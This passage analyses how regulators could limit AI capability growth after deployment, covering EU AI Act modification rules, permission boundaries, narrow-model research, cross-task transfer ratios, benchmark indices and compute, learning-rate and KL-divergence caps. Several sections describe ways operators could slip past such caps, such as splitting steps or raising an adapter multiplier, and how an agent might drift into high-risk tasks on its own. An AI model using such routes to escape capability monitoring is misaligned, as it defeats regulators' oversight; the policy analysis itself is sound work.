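Another limit of the European definitions is that Article 3(18) defines a system's performance only as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. If the recruiting tool became good at breaking into computers, its performance in this sense would not change. The required risk management might still reveal the problem, but only if somebody thought to look for it.

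CERRE wants the European authorities to publish lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial, and warns them against a reading so strict that companies stop improving their products. It also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the paper's series. Their interest in easy updates is one reason to look for other views on which changes should count as substantial, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

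Customer service for kitchen appliances is not on the list of high-risk uses, so none of these duties would apply to the retailer's assistant. They could apply if managers began using the assistant to decide which employees to promote. A ban on capability growth could use the European method but would have to cover many more systems.

### The domain of a general-purpose model

The model underneath the assistant is harder to fit into this scheme, because its developer sells it for almost any use. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually lack an initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved purpose with which to compare a change. (The Commission has separate guidelines for people who modify general-purpose models, which use computation as a measure.)

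A developer cannot solve the problem just by writing a narrow purpose into its terms of service. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's purpose depends on everything the provider publishes about it, including advertising. If the provider presents the system as useful for nearly everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its purpose. A disclaimer doesn't help when the rest of the material promotes the excluded use. The draft isn't binding, and it concerns how to classify systems rather than what they may learn. But the same reasoning would apply to a declared domain, which means little unless it matches how the operator sells and runs the system.

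People can also move a system out of its domain without deciding to. CERRE imagines a company that gives all its employees a general assistant. Human resources staff use it to summarise applicants' CVs, and some later ask it to compare the candidates. The company may now have a recruiting tool, though nobody chose to buy one. The problem is harder with an *agent*, a system that plans and uses tools to pursue a goal on its own, because it might take on a high-risk task as one step in a larger job. CERRE considers the European rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to agents because the rule rests on the assumption that a person chose the new purpose.

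These difficulties are a reason to declare a domain for each product, such as the retailer's assistant, rather than for the model it runs on. The regulator could then ask what the assistant is for and what it is connected to. But this would require a very large number of declarations from companies, most of which know little about AI. Wilf-Townsend expects learning in use to separate control over models from expertise about them. Here, the retailer would have to predict what its assistant might learn, which even the model's developer might struggle to do.

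### Four ways to draw the boundary

Suppose in January the assistant answers billing questions by looking up one order at a time, and passes anything complicated to the staff. Its database connection also accepts SQL, the standard language for searching databases, but the house rules include only the simple lookup. In March, a customer asks why she paid twice for a toaster. The assistant writes an SQL query that matches her payments with her orders and finds the duplicate. The staff mark the conversation as good, the adapter trains on it, and the query goes into the notes. By May, the assistant is writing its own queries for all kinds of billing questions.

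Whether it has left its domain depends on how the approval draws the boundary.

| Boundary | What the approval might contain | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Task list | "Answer questions about orders, refunds and faults" | Read a sample of conversations |
| Training data | "Train only on marked customer conversations" | Inspect the data before each training run |
| Tools and permissions | "Read the current customer's records; issue refunds up to €200" | Let the database and refund tool reject everything else |
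| Type of user | "Serve the retailer's customers and service staff" | Require a login |

Whether the new queries stay within the declared domain depends on how the task list is worded. Finding a duplicate payment is part of answering a question about an order, so the assistant is probably still within its domain. If the list had instead read "look up an order by its number", the new queries would fall outside the domain, but so would many harmless improvements. A task list describes what the assistant should achieve for the customer but specifies little about the skills it may use. Writing queries is one such skill, and the assistant could use it for many tasks that are not on the list.

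A boundary around training data is easier to check, because an inspector can look at the data before the Sunday job runs. The billing conversations would pass a rule that only required an approved source, but they now contain SQL, so a stricter rule that excluded computer code would stop the adapter from training on them. Either rule would miss the assistant's notes if it used the AI Act's definition of training data, which is data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, because writing notes doesn't fit any parameters. The assistant could then fill its notes with working queries even if code were kept out of the adapter's training data. Restricting the data also doesn't guarantee that the adapter improves only at the declared task, since training on one kind of task can improve performance on others.

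Permissions are the clearest way to enforce the boundary. If the assistant's account can read only the records of the customer in the conversation, the database will reject queries for anyone else's records, however they are written. The assistant can then write any query without leaving the boundary. But suppose the account can read every customer's payments, because in January the assistant knew only the simple lookup and nobody saw a danger. By May, the assistant can do much more with the same permission. The retailer should therefore set permissions for the most skilful system that might ever hold them, and the regulator should review them whenever a test shows a large gain.

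A boundary around users would not detect the change, because the same customers are asking the same questions. It does have some influence on what the assistant learns. People with broken dishwashers rarely ask for help attacking computer networks, so the assistant gets little practice at it. If the retailer opened the assistant to software developers, its weekly training data would be very different.

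These boundaries resemble the layers at which CERRE thinks a system's risks change: the model, its connections and tools, its safeguards, and the arrangements for human oversight. For the assistant, the most useful combination would be strict permissions and a plain task list. A regulator can see from the task list what the product is for, and the permissions limit what the assistant can do even when no one is reading the logs.

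### When ability outgrows permission

The main objection to a declared domain is that it limits a system's permitted uses but not its abilities. The assistant can write database queries in May whether or not its account can read any data of interest. A thief who copied the system would get that skill, and so would the retailer's finance department if it widened the account's access next year. People who want to stop capability growth itself still see a danger in an ability that the system isn't allowed to use.

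A system can also become worse without leaving its domain. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a coding system that learns to write exploits from legitimate work. Wilf-Townsend describes a general model that a software company has retrained for the insurance industry. An insurance agent who uses the tool for a long time unintentionally makes it discriminate illegally between clients. The tool does only insurance work, so it would pass a test of its domain.

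One reply is that society already accepts this kind of limit for people. Pharmacists know enough to poison their customers, but the law restricts what they may dispense rather than what they know. The comparison works fairly well for an assistant that stays on the retailer's computers behind a restricted database account, because software outside the model enforces the limit even if the assistant's behavior has changed. It works less well for a system that somebody else can copy in minutes and run with different permissions.

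Enforcement also depends on who controls the system. CERRE notes that a developer serving many customers through an online interface may find it difficult or impossible to monitor how they all use its model. The developer may see the retailer's questions and answers without knowing which databases the scaffold can reach. The AI Act relieves a provider of certain duties to help its customers comply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE asks whether such a provider should also have to add technical safeguards. A limit on learning would need them, because a contract term cannot block a database query.

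Permissions are a good way to limit the damage a system can do as its capabilities grow, and in some deployments that may be all a regulator needs, but they are not evidence that the growth has stopped.

### Making a model narrow

Using a model that lacked the unwanted abilities would address the objection more fully, because no change of permissions could bring them out. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies two ways to build such a model. A developer can train a model on a narrow task from the start, or take a general model and remove what isn't needed for the task.

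To examine the first method, they gave small neural networks an artificial puzzle made of zeros and ones. Each input had 4 control bits and 64 task bits. Every control bit was linked to its own set of 4 task bits, and when it was switched on, the network had to say whether that set contained an odd or even number of ones. This property is called *parity*. If all four control bits were on, the network had to give the parity of all 16 linked bits together:

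y = x(1) ⊕ x(2) ⊕ … ⊕ x(16)

Here the x's are the 16 linked bits, and ⊕ gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Solving the combined puzzle is the narrow skill the researchers wanted.

When Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the combined puzzle alone, none had learned it after 2 billion examples. When they added the four simple puzzles, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined one, typically within 200 million examples. They suggest that the first layer of a successful network works out the parity of each small set, so the next layer has to combine only four results. Without the simple puzzles, the network has to discover the whole 16-bit rule at once.

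If practical skills depend on one another in this way, a regulator that required narrow training could make some useful narrow systems almost impossible to build. An assistant might need to learn a lot about language and the world before it could resolve a billing dispute. Michaud and colleagues note that their puzzle is fairly contrived and that developers can train good specialised models in many fields. Self-driving cars, for instance, do not need to learn from huge amounts of general text.

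The second method depends on whether a network keeps its skills in separate places. The researchers trained networks on two families of puzzles, each with its own combined puzzle, and then tried to remove one combined skill while keeping the other. They measured how much each *neuron*, a small computing unit in the network, contributed to the wanted skill, deleted the least important neurons first, and briefly trained the rest on the wanted puzzle. If the skills had been stored separately, the unwanted one would have disappeared, but in many networks a little more training could bring part of it back. The result varied with the random starting point of training, and in some networks the two skills could be separated cleanly.

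A different procedure worked better. Before deleting anything, the researchers trained the network further on the wanted puzzle while minimising

L + λ Σ ‖θ(g)‖

where L is the network's error on the wanted puzzle, θ(g) is the group of weights belonging to neuron g, ‖θ(g)‖ is the size of that group, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Every neuron now had a cost, so the training shrank those that did not help with the wanted skill. Afterwards, the researchers could not recover the unwanted skill, however many or few neurons they removed.

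They also tried to make more realistic models smaller. One task was to recognise only the even digits in a collection of handwritten numbers. Another was to predict text in Python code files with Llama-3.2-1B, a language model of about a billion parameters. On both tasks, deleting parts of a general model and retraining the rest was more efficient than training a small model from scratch or using *distillation*, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one.

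Those results are encouraging for anyone who wants a small specialized model, but they do not show whether the model has lost its other skills, which is the regulator's question. Michaud and colleagues showed that a smaller model could remain good at Python, but they did not test the reduced digit and language models outside the narrow tasks. They also found that deleting random parts of the language model worked about as well, after retraining, as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. This suggests that the model has no separate "Python" section that a developer could keep while deleting the rest, or at least none that their fairly simple method could find.

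A model that is narrow at release may not stay narrow if it keeps learning. The retailer could start with a reduced model that knew nothing about programming, and the Sunday adapter might still begin to teach it SQL in March. Supposedly deleted puzzle skills have returned after brief retraining, which is a reason for caution, although the retailer would be training on complaints rather than on the skills it had removed. A narrow model would still give the regulator a better starting point, because the frozen reference would be less capable and a new skill would stand out more clearly in later tests.

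How far developers can take this may depend on what general ability consists of. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. A general model may contain many separate mechanisms for particular tasks, in which case a developer should be able to copy the relevant ones into a competent specialist. Or its intelligence may come largely from a single general method, in which case a specialist as strong as the general model could be hard to build. In the second case, a retailer that wanted an assistant good enough for six-step disputes would have to accept many of the model's other abilities too.

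## Whether gains stay narrow or spread to other tasks

A regulator can check whether an update has made a system more capable in general without having to define general capability. After each update, the regulator tests the system on tasks that were not part of the training. The update passes if those scores have barely changed and fails if they have risen broadly.

Testing whether gains spread to other tasks comes close to addressing what worries many supporters of a ban. People who fear general superintelligence are concerned about breadth, because a system that can plan, program, persuade and do research has many ways to reach a goal, and people can't block all of them. They wouldn't worry about an assistant that became the world's best at diagnosing dishwashers. On this view, improvement counts as adaptation if it is limited to the system's job, however large it is, and as growth if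 it extends to everything. The retailer could therefore raise the share of complaints its assistant resolves from 60% to 95%, an increase that a strict margin over a frozen reference might forbid.

This test checks where an improvement appears, rather than whether the update was meant for the assistant's declared domain. The database queries that began with a double payment for a toaster were arguably within that domain. To test how general the new skill was, the regulator would give the assistant programming problems unrelated to shops. If its scores on those problems had also risen, the skill's origin in the toaster payment would not excuse the wider gain.

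### A ratio of gains

A simple measure divides the average gain on untrained tasks by the average gain on trained ones:

S = (average gain on untrained tasks) / (average gain on trained tasks)

Each gain is a capability delta against the frozen reference. A value of 0 means that nothing spread, and 1 means that the untrained tasks gained as much as the trained ones. A negative value means that the system got worse elsewhere. Here are two invented results for the assistant, in percentages of questions answered correctly:

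| Test | Approved system | After a narrow update | After a broad update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer complaints (trained) | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Programming | 40 | 40 | 46 |
| Mathematics | 50 | 51 | 55 |
| Summarising reports | 70 | 71 | 76 |
| Planning a journey | 30 | 30 | 37 |
| Average gain on untrained tests | | 0.5 | 6 |
| S | | 0.05 | 0.6 |

A retailer that looked only at complaints would see no difference between the two updates.

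The ratio shouldn't be the whole rule. An update that adds 2 points on complaints and 1 point on other tasks has a ratio of 0.5. One that adds 30 points on complaints and 6 on other tasks has a ratio of only 0.2, although its gain on other tasks is six times as large. An operator could also lower its ratio by training harder on the target task. A sensible regulator would therefore also limit the average gain on untrained tasks, and use the ratio mainly to describe the kind of change.

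The result also depends on which untrained tasks the tester picks. If the adapter was trained only on emails about dishwashers, answering emails about washing machines counts as an untrained task, but hardly anyone would call an improvement there general. The regulator could pick tasks at random from a large pool, some similar to the job and others less so, and keep the selection secret until the test.

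### Why scores rise together

Testing many unrelated skills after every update is expensive, but there is some evidence that a single score could stand in for all of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings of the same models, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, as between benchmarks from the same category.

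In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying variable, *g*, for general intelligence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies Spearman's analysis to language models, treating each model as a test-taker.

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst puts the columns on a common scale by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then calculates the correlation between every pair of columns. Next comes a search for the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum is the *first principal component*, and its share of the total variation is

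ρ = λ(1) / (λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(K))

where K is the number of benchmarks and each λ is the amount of variation that one component accounts for. With five benchmarks the λ's add up to 5. Krakauer found a λ(1) of 4.50 for 19 models, so a single component accounted for 90% of the variation. The figure for human tests is typically 40–60%. His five weights were almost equal, which makes a model's general score little more than the average of its standardised results.

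The share varies a good deal with the models and tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. An early analysis of 29 models, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews, found three factors instead of one. Krakauer found that the share fell from 92% to 64% after models trained to reason at length appeared, but he had only four models for the later period, so the drop may mean very little.

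A strong general factor does not show that training one skill improves the others. Pupils who are good at mathematics are often good at French, but we don't expect geometry lessons to improve their French. Krakauer argues that models' scores would rise together even without such transfer, because later models are better at nearly everything, models learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers work towards the benchmarks they know. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), also found a general factor. According to Krakauer, they concluded that it reflected achievement rather than intelligence.

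Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. They resemble the two possibilities that Michaud and colleagues raised about general ability. In a "deep" world, raising one underlying ability improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models improve across the board because developers pay to train each ability separately. The essay slightly favours the contingent world, based on what it calls weak evidence. After the general component, the next largest pattern in Epoch's data set Anthropic's Claude models apart as good at working with tools but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product.

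### Could a single index detect a small update?

The best-known single number is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). It can compare models that have taken different tests because it estimates the difficulty of each benchmark along with the ability of each model. The formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half the marks. Epoch fits all three quantities to the whole collection of scores at once, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

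Suppose an update raises a model's score by 2 percentage points on every benchmark where it scores around 50%. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope of 0.21, one ECI point corresponds to about 5 percentage points, so the gain equals roughly 0.4 ECI points. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, the same gain equals about 1 ECI point. Both figures are much smaller than the published uncertainty. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 5 at 161.6, with a 90% interval from 158.9 to 164.7.

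The frontier has advanced by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, or about 0.27 a week. Even if the retailer's weekly adapters improved as fast as the frontier, each would move the index by only a small fraction of that interval.

Those intervals are wider than a comparison of two versions needs, because they include uncertainty about the benchmarks that both versions share. A regulator could give the frozen reference and the update the same tests and hold the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed, as Epoch AI does for its indices of particular fields. Much of the uncertainty would cancel out, but the tests would still need enough questions. The regulator would also have to freeze an edition of the index, since Epoch AI warns that adding new data can shift the values of models whose own scores have not changed.

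The index would be more useful if considered alongside the benchmark scores it fails to predict. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, concedes that one number can't fully capture a model's capabilities. Claude models scored higher than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Comparing predicted and actual scores after an update could separate a broad gain, which raises the index, from a narrow one, which appears as an unexpectedly high score on a single test.

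### What happens when a model trains on one subject

Researchers can test directly whether gains spread by training a model on one subject and testing it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems by two methods. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, limited to those that reached the right answer. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempted each problem 16 times and was rewarded for correct final answers. The researchers then tested it on mathematics, on other reasoning (science, coding, planning and medical exams), and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage.

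| Average score, four tests each | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (trained) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning tasks | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

Over the eight untrained tests, S, the ratio defined above, is 0.54 for reinforcement learning and −0.21 for supervised fine-tuning. Both methods taught the model a great deal of mathematics, but supervised fine-tuning made it much worse at simple tasks. Part of that loss may be a change of habit. When the researchers asked the supervised model for a resignation email, it filled its reasoning with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", as if it were solving an equation.

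One test, ACPBench, strongly affects these figures. Without it, the S for reinforcement learning falls from 0.54 to 0.32. On this set of planning questions, the original model scored 10.7%, worse than guessing would give with the usual four options, and every trained version scored between 65% and 69%. The original model probably struggled with the question format, and a tester who had elicited its abilities properly might have measured a much smaller gain.

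Huan and colleagues use a similar ratio, the *Transferability Index*, but they divide each gain by the starting score, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate the average. A second supervised version, trained on solutions without long reasoning, improved only from 27.7 to about 32 in mathematics. Its index for other reasoning was +741.5%, but without one test, ACPBench, it would have been about −25%. A regulator ruling on that update would have needed to look at the individual scores.

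They also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word choices far less than supervised training did, although its gains spread further. How much an update changes a model is therefore a poor guide to how widely it improves the model.

Later evidence complicates the contrast between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that models' ability on unfamiliar problems first rose and then fell during supervised training, and that reinforcement learning mostly restored what was lost. If an operator's approved system had already lost some ability in this way, an update that restored it would look like broad growth.

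The retailer's Sunday job is a form of supervised training, but the assistant learns from its own successful conversations rather than from a larger model's. *ROSS* (2026) includes a closer comparison, in which a model learned mathematics from its own attempts and improved on all the measured coding and instruction-following scores. Plain supervised training on successful attempts improved three of those scores more than the paper's own, more selective method did. Training on code affected mathematics less consistently, with the model losing 1.8 points on one competition and gaining 1.6 and 2.7 on two others.

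Other work from 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether gains spread. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict how a computer terminal would respond to commands. Its score on that task rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Without further training, it also improved by 11.5 points at predicting responses in software engineering, 11.8 in web search and 5.0 in calls to outside tools, which gives an S of about 0.66. The gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so even a short update can improve performance on other tasks. But all four tests involve predicting an environment's response, which the model had not been trained to do before, so some of the early gain may have come from learning what the task was.

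In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model reached about 97% on a logic test only after training on logic. When it trained on other subjects, its score mostly levelled off at roughly 30%. The researchers suspect that the model had seen too little logic in its original training for training in other subjects to build on. *GlyphBench* (2026), by contrast, reports that practice on games improved several kinds of reasoning across a set of 31 tasks outside the games.

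*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports the most awkward result for the retailer. The model got better at software engineering even though its training material contained no software-engineering tasks. The researchers think it had learned to organise long pieces of work, though they did not establish which features of the office tasks were responsible. A six-step billing dispute is also a long piece of office work, so an adapter that taught the assistant to handle such disputes might improve its programming even if the training data contained no code.

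Researchers knew well before these experiments that training in one subject can improve performance in another. Pacchiardi and colleagues, who list unintended transfer among the risks of systems that keep learning, cite an earlier finding that including computer code in a model's initial training improves its reasoning in ordinary language. Initial training is far larger than the training of a weekly adapter, but the recent results suggest that updates can have similar effects. These effects spread too unevenly to predict from the subject of the training, so a regulator would have to measure them. The unevenness also makes general tests less reliable for detecting capabilities that nobody listed. Such tests would probably detect the effect of the office training, but could easily miss a gain as isolated as the one in logic.

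### Dangerous specialists and harmless generalists

A dangerous update can pass a test of generality, because attacking a hospital's network, for example, doesn't require a general superintelligence. If an adapter made a system 30 points better at breaking into computers and no better at anything else, its S would be close to 0, the best possible result. The same would be true of a narrow gain in designing pathogens.

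An overall index would be little help here. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index's benchmarks include almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch adds 34 to calculate a separate Cyber ECI. An earlier version of that index, in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. An early checkpoint of the same model had been close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. This shows how much cybersecurity skill can differ between two versions of a model, though not that the improvement was confined to cybersecurity.

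The opposite mistake is to block a harmless update because it improves performance on many tasks. Suppose the retailer's adapter learns to keep track of a forty-page warranty. The assistant may then do better on legal contracts, scientific papers and large computer programs, which are also long. The update's S would be high, and the retailer would have to withdraw it even though it only made the assistant better at handling long texts.

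Whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose of the ban. Someone who wants to stop broad growth could argue that the test worked, because reading long documents lets a system carry out long plans, while someone who wants to stop dangerous systems would think it blocked a useful product for no reason. Allowing small gains on untrained tasks would spare some of these updates, but no threshold can satisfy both people.

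The more serious mistake is letting a dangerous specialist pass. A fairly good remedy is for the regulator to test dangerous skills separately and give each its own margin over the frozen reference, whatever the ratio is for the rest. The list of skills can be short because the general tests check for broad growth. Governments already do some of this testing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks progress in cyber capabilities separately to help governments prepare, and it tested both the earlier and later checkpoints of Mythos Preview.

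Each entry still has to be specific, because a regulator with one entry for "cybersecurity" could miss a large gain in half of the subject. Epoch distinguishes finding a flaw in software from building an attack that exploits it, and Mythos Preview's clear advance was in building attacks. Epoch knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it looked at the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations. That number exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, but the organisations may simply have spent more on looking.

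Separate tests of dangerous skills don't help if a system becomes general one harmless job at a time. In Epoch's contingent world, developers already make general models in roughly this way, by training each ability separately. The retailer could teach its assistant bookkeeping one month, contract law the next and programming after that, and every update would have a low S because each gain stayed within its intended task. To notice the change, the regulator would have to count every task outside the original approval as untrained, including those the operator has deliberately taught since.

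## Caps on learning rate, computation, update volume and memory

Checking that an operator has stayed under caps on computation, learning rate, number of updates and memory size takes little more than a log file, whereas testing whether gains spread to other tasks requires running a large pool of tasks after every update. An operator that stays under the caps is allowed to keep the updated system, regardless of what the system can now do.

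### Why count computation

Scher and colleagues settled for limiting computation because they want the limit to apply before training, when nobody can reliably predict a system's capabilities. A ban on training comes too late once someone has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running. Governments would then also have to control how people use AI, which is more invasive. Computation can be limited in advance because anyone planning a large training run has to know roughly how much it will need, at least to book the chips.

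Proponents of caps also want a numerical limit because it leaves less room for argument. One precedent they cite is the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. That cap hindered the development of larger warheads at least somewhat.

Their draft sets limits at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column of the table shows how long a run at each limit would take on 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) running at their full rated speed.

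| Computation in one run | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Report, approval and monitoring | 1 to 10 weeks |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | The same for new models, but prohibited for post-training | 10 weeks to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | More than 2 years |

Any cluster larger than sixteen H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor. This rule and the restriction on training runs support each other, since an illegal run on the largest unmonitored cluster would take years.

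For a training run in the monitored range, a country must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must approve the run in writing, and the run may use only techniques on an approved list. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, the treaty's technical body can pause the run. Scher and colleagues therefore use capability as a criterion, but only for runs large enough to be monitored.

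*Post-training* is any training after a model's initial training on large amounts of data. It also includes all further training of models that existed before the agreement. Its limit is lower because of those older models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the weights of many would already be public when a treaty took effect. Governments can't stop people from running these models, but Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications. Training the retailer's adapter counts as post-training, so its limit is 10²³ FLOP.

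The draft's definition of a *training run* covers all search and learning methods that optimise parameters, including reinforcement learning and a model's practice against copies of itself. These methods need not use gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The definition covers the Sunday adapter but not the notes. The restrictions on research similarly cover new training algorithms but not new ways of prompting.

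The numbers are provisional. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same three limits and calls them guesses that need further study.

### The Sunday job in FLOP

The retailer can estimate its own computation with a formula that the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend for many language models:

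C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of *tokens* (the pieces of words that a model processes), counted again on each pass through the training data. Suppose the licensed model has 100 billion parameters and the job makes three passes through 5,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each. D is then 30 million, and C is 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The true figure is somewhat lower because the main model's weights stay fixed.

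The retailer can check the result against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed it achieves. Eight H100s running for 90 minutes at 40% of peak speed perform 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is close to the original result.

The Sunday job therefore uses about 1/550 of the computation at which monitoring begins. The retailer would need almost 2.8 million marked conversations a week to reach that threshold, and a year of its current jobs combined would still fall below it.

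### The European one-third rule

The European Union also uses computation to judge modifications, though for a different purpose. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has duties such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. The European Commission thinks another company that modifies the model should become a provider too only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indication of such a change.

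The retailer probably doesn't know how much computation went into its licensed model. If it can't estimate the figure, it uses a third of a legal threshold as the limit instead. For models in the AI Act's highest risk class, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than 180,000 times the computation used by the Sunday job and 33 times the most that the MIRI draft would allow for post-training. For other general-purpose models, the limit is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is still more than 1,800 times what the Sunday job uses.

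Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a third of the computation on the same model means a third of the tokens. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. Another company could train it on up to 12 trillion more without meeting the criterion. The Commission made the limit relative so that it would treat large and small models equally, since the same change takes less computation on a small model.

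The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, and its *General FAQ* on the guidelines describes such cases as exceptional. A company whose modification qualifies mainly has to document what it changed and the data it used, unless the model belongs to the highest risk class. The high threshold may be reasonable for deciding who must document changes, but a ban on capability growth could not use the same one.

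The one-third rule also applies only to companies other than the original provider. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the guidelines, the provider's own later training is part of the same model's lifecycle and never produces a new model. This would be a serious gap in a ban, because the original developer is best placed to make the model more capable. The retailer's case might also fall outside the rule. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an online interface, control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified it. If the developer trains the adapter on its own servers, the modification could count as the developer's, and the rule wouldn't apply.

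It is not entirely clear which version of these guidelines is the latest. The European Commission's page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives dates in April and July 2026 for guidelines on the same subject, but describes no change to the one-third rule. The guidelines aren't binding, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers who neglect their duties.

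*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) summarises a 2025 proposal by Hacker and Holweg to classify modifications by kind. Extensive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and *jailbreaking* (getting a model past its safeguards) would count as substantial, while prompts, document search and minor fine-tuning would not. Jailbreaking can take almost no computation, so this list covers changes that a one-third rule misses. But the retailer would have to argue about whether its adapter was minor, and the numerical threshold was meant to avoid such arguments.

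### What a learning-rate cap bounds

A regulator could try to limit how far training moves the weights. At each step, the training software calculates a change for every weight and multiplies it by the *learning rate*. After T steps, the distance that a weight has moved is at most

|w(T) − w(0)| ≤ η × s × T

where η is the learning rate and s is the largest change calculated at any step, before the multiplication. A cap on η alone bounds nothing, because the operator can halve the rate and double the number of steps. In the simplest form of training it can also multiply the measure of error by ten, which makes s ten times larger.

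Most developers of language models use an *optimiser* (the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights) called Adam or a close relative. Adam divides each change by its recent typical size, so the result is usually about 1 before it is multiplied by the learning rate, and scaling the error makes little difference. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, a weight can move by up to about 0.1 if all the steps go in the same direction. If the directions are random, most steps cancel and the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, which gives about 0.001.

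Many weights in a language model have a size of a few hundredths. A change of 0.1 could reverse the sign of such a weight, while a change of 0.001 would barely affect it. How far a weight moves depends on the training data, which a cap on learning rate and steps does not account for. A week of varied complaints might push a weight back and forth, whereas thousands of conversations that teach the same habit might push it steadily in one direction.

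An adapter gives the operator another way to get around the cap. Its output is usually multiplied by a fixed number, chosen by the operator, before it reaches the main model. Raising that number increases the effect of the same small change in the weights. A better rule would cap the total distance between the current weights and the approved ones, including the effect of the multiplier. The retailer could calculate that distance from two files in a few minutes. But two changes of equal size can affect the assistant quite differently, so the regulator might prefer to measure the assistant's answers.

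### How far the answers have moved

The usual measure of change in a model's answers is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL:

KL = Σ p(y) × ln( p(y) / q(y) )

The sum covers every possible answer y to a given question, where p(y) is the probability that the updated system gives that answer and q(y) is the probability that the frozen reference does. KL is zero if the two systems behave identically and large if the updated system often gives answers that the reference almost never gives.

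Suppose the January assistant passes a warranty dispute to the staff 90% of the time and settles it alone 10% of the time. After an update, it does each half the time. The KL for that question is 0.51. Suppose a customer also asks for the name of the retailer's new dishwasher. The January assistant has a 0.1% chance of guessing the name, and the updated assistant gives it correctly 99% of the time. The KL for this question is 6.8, so learning one product name counts for about thirteen times as much as a large change in how the assistant handles disputes.

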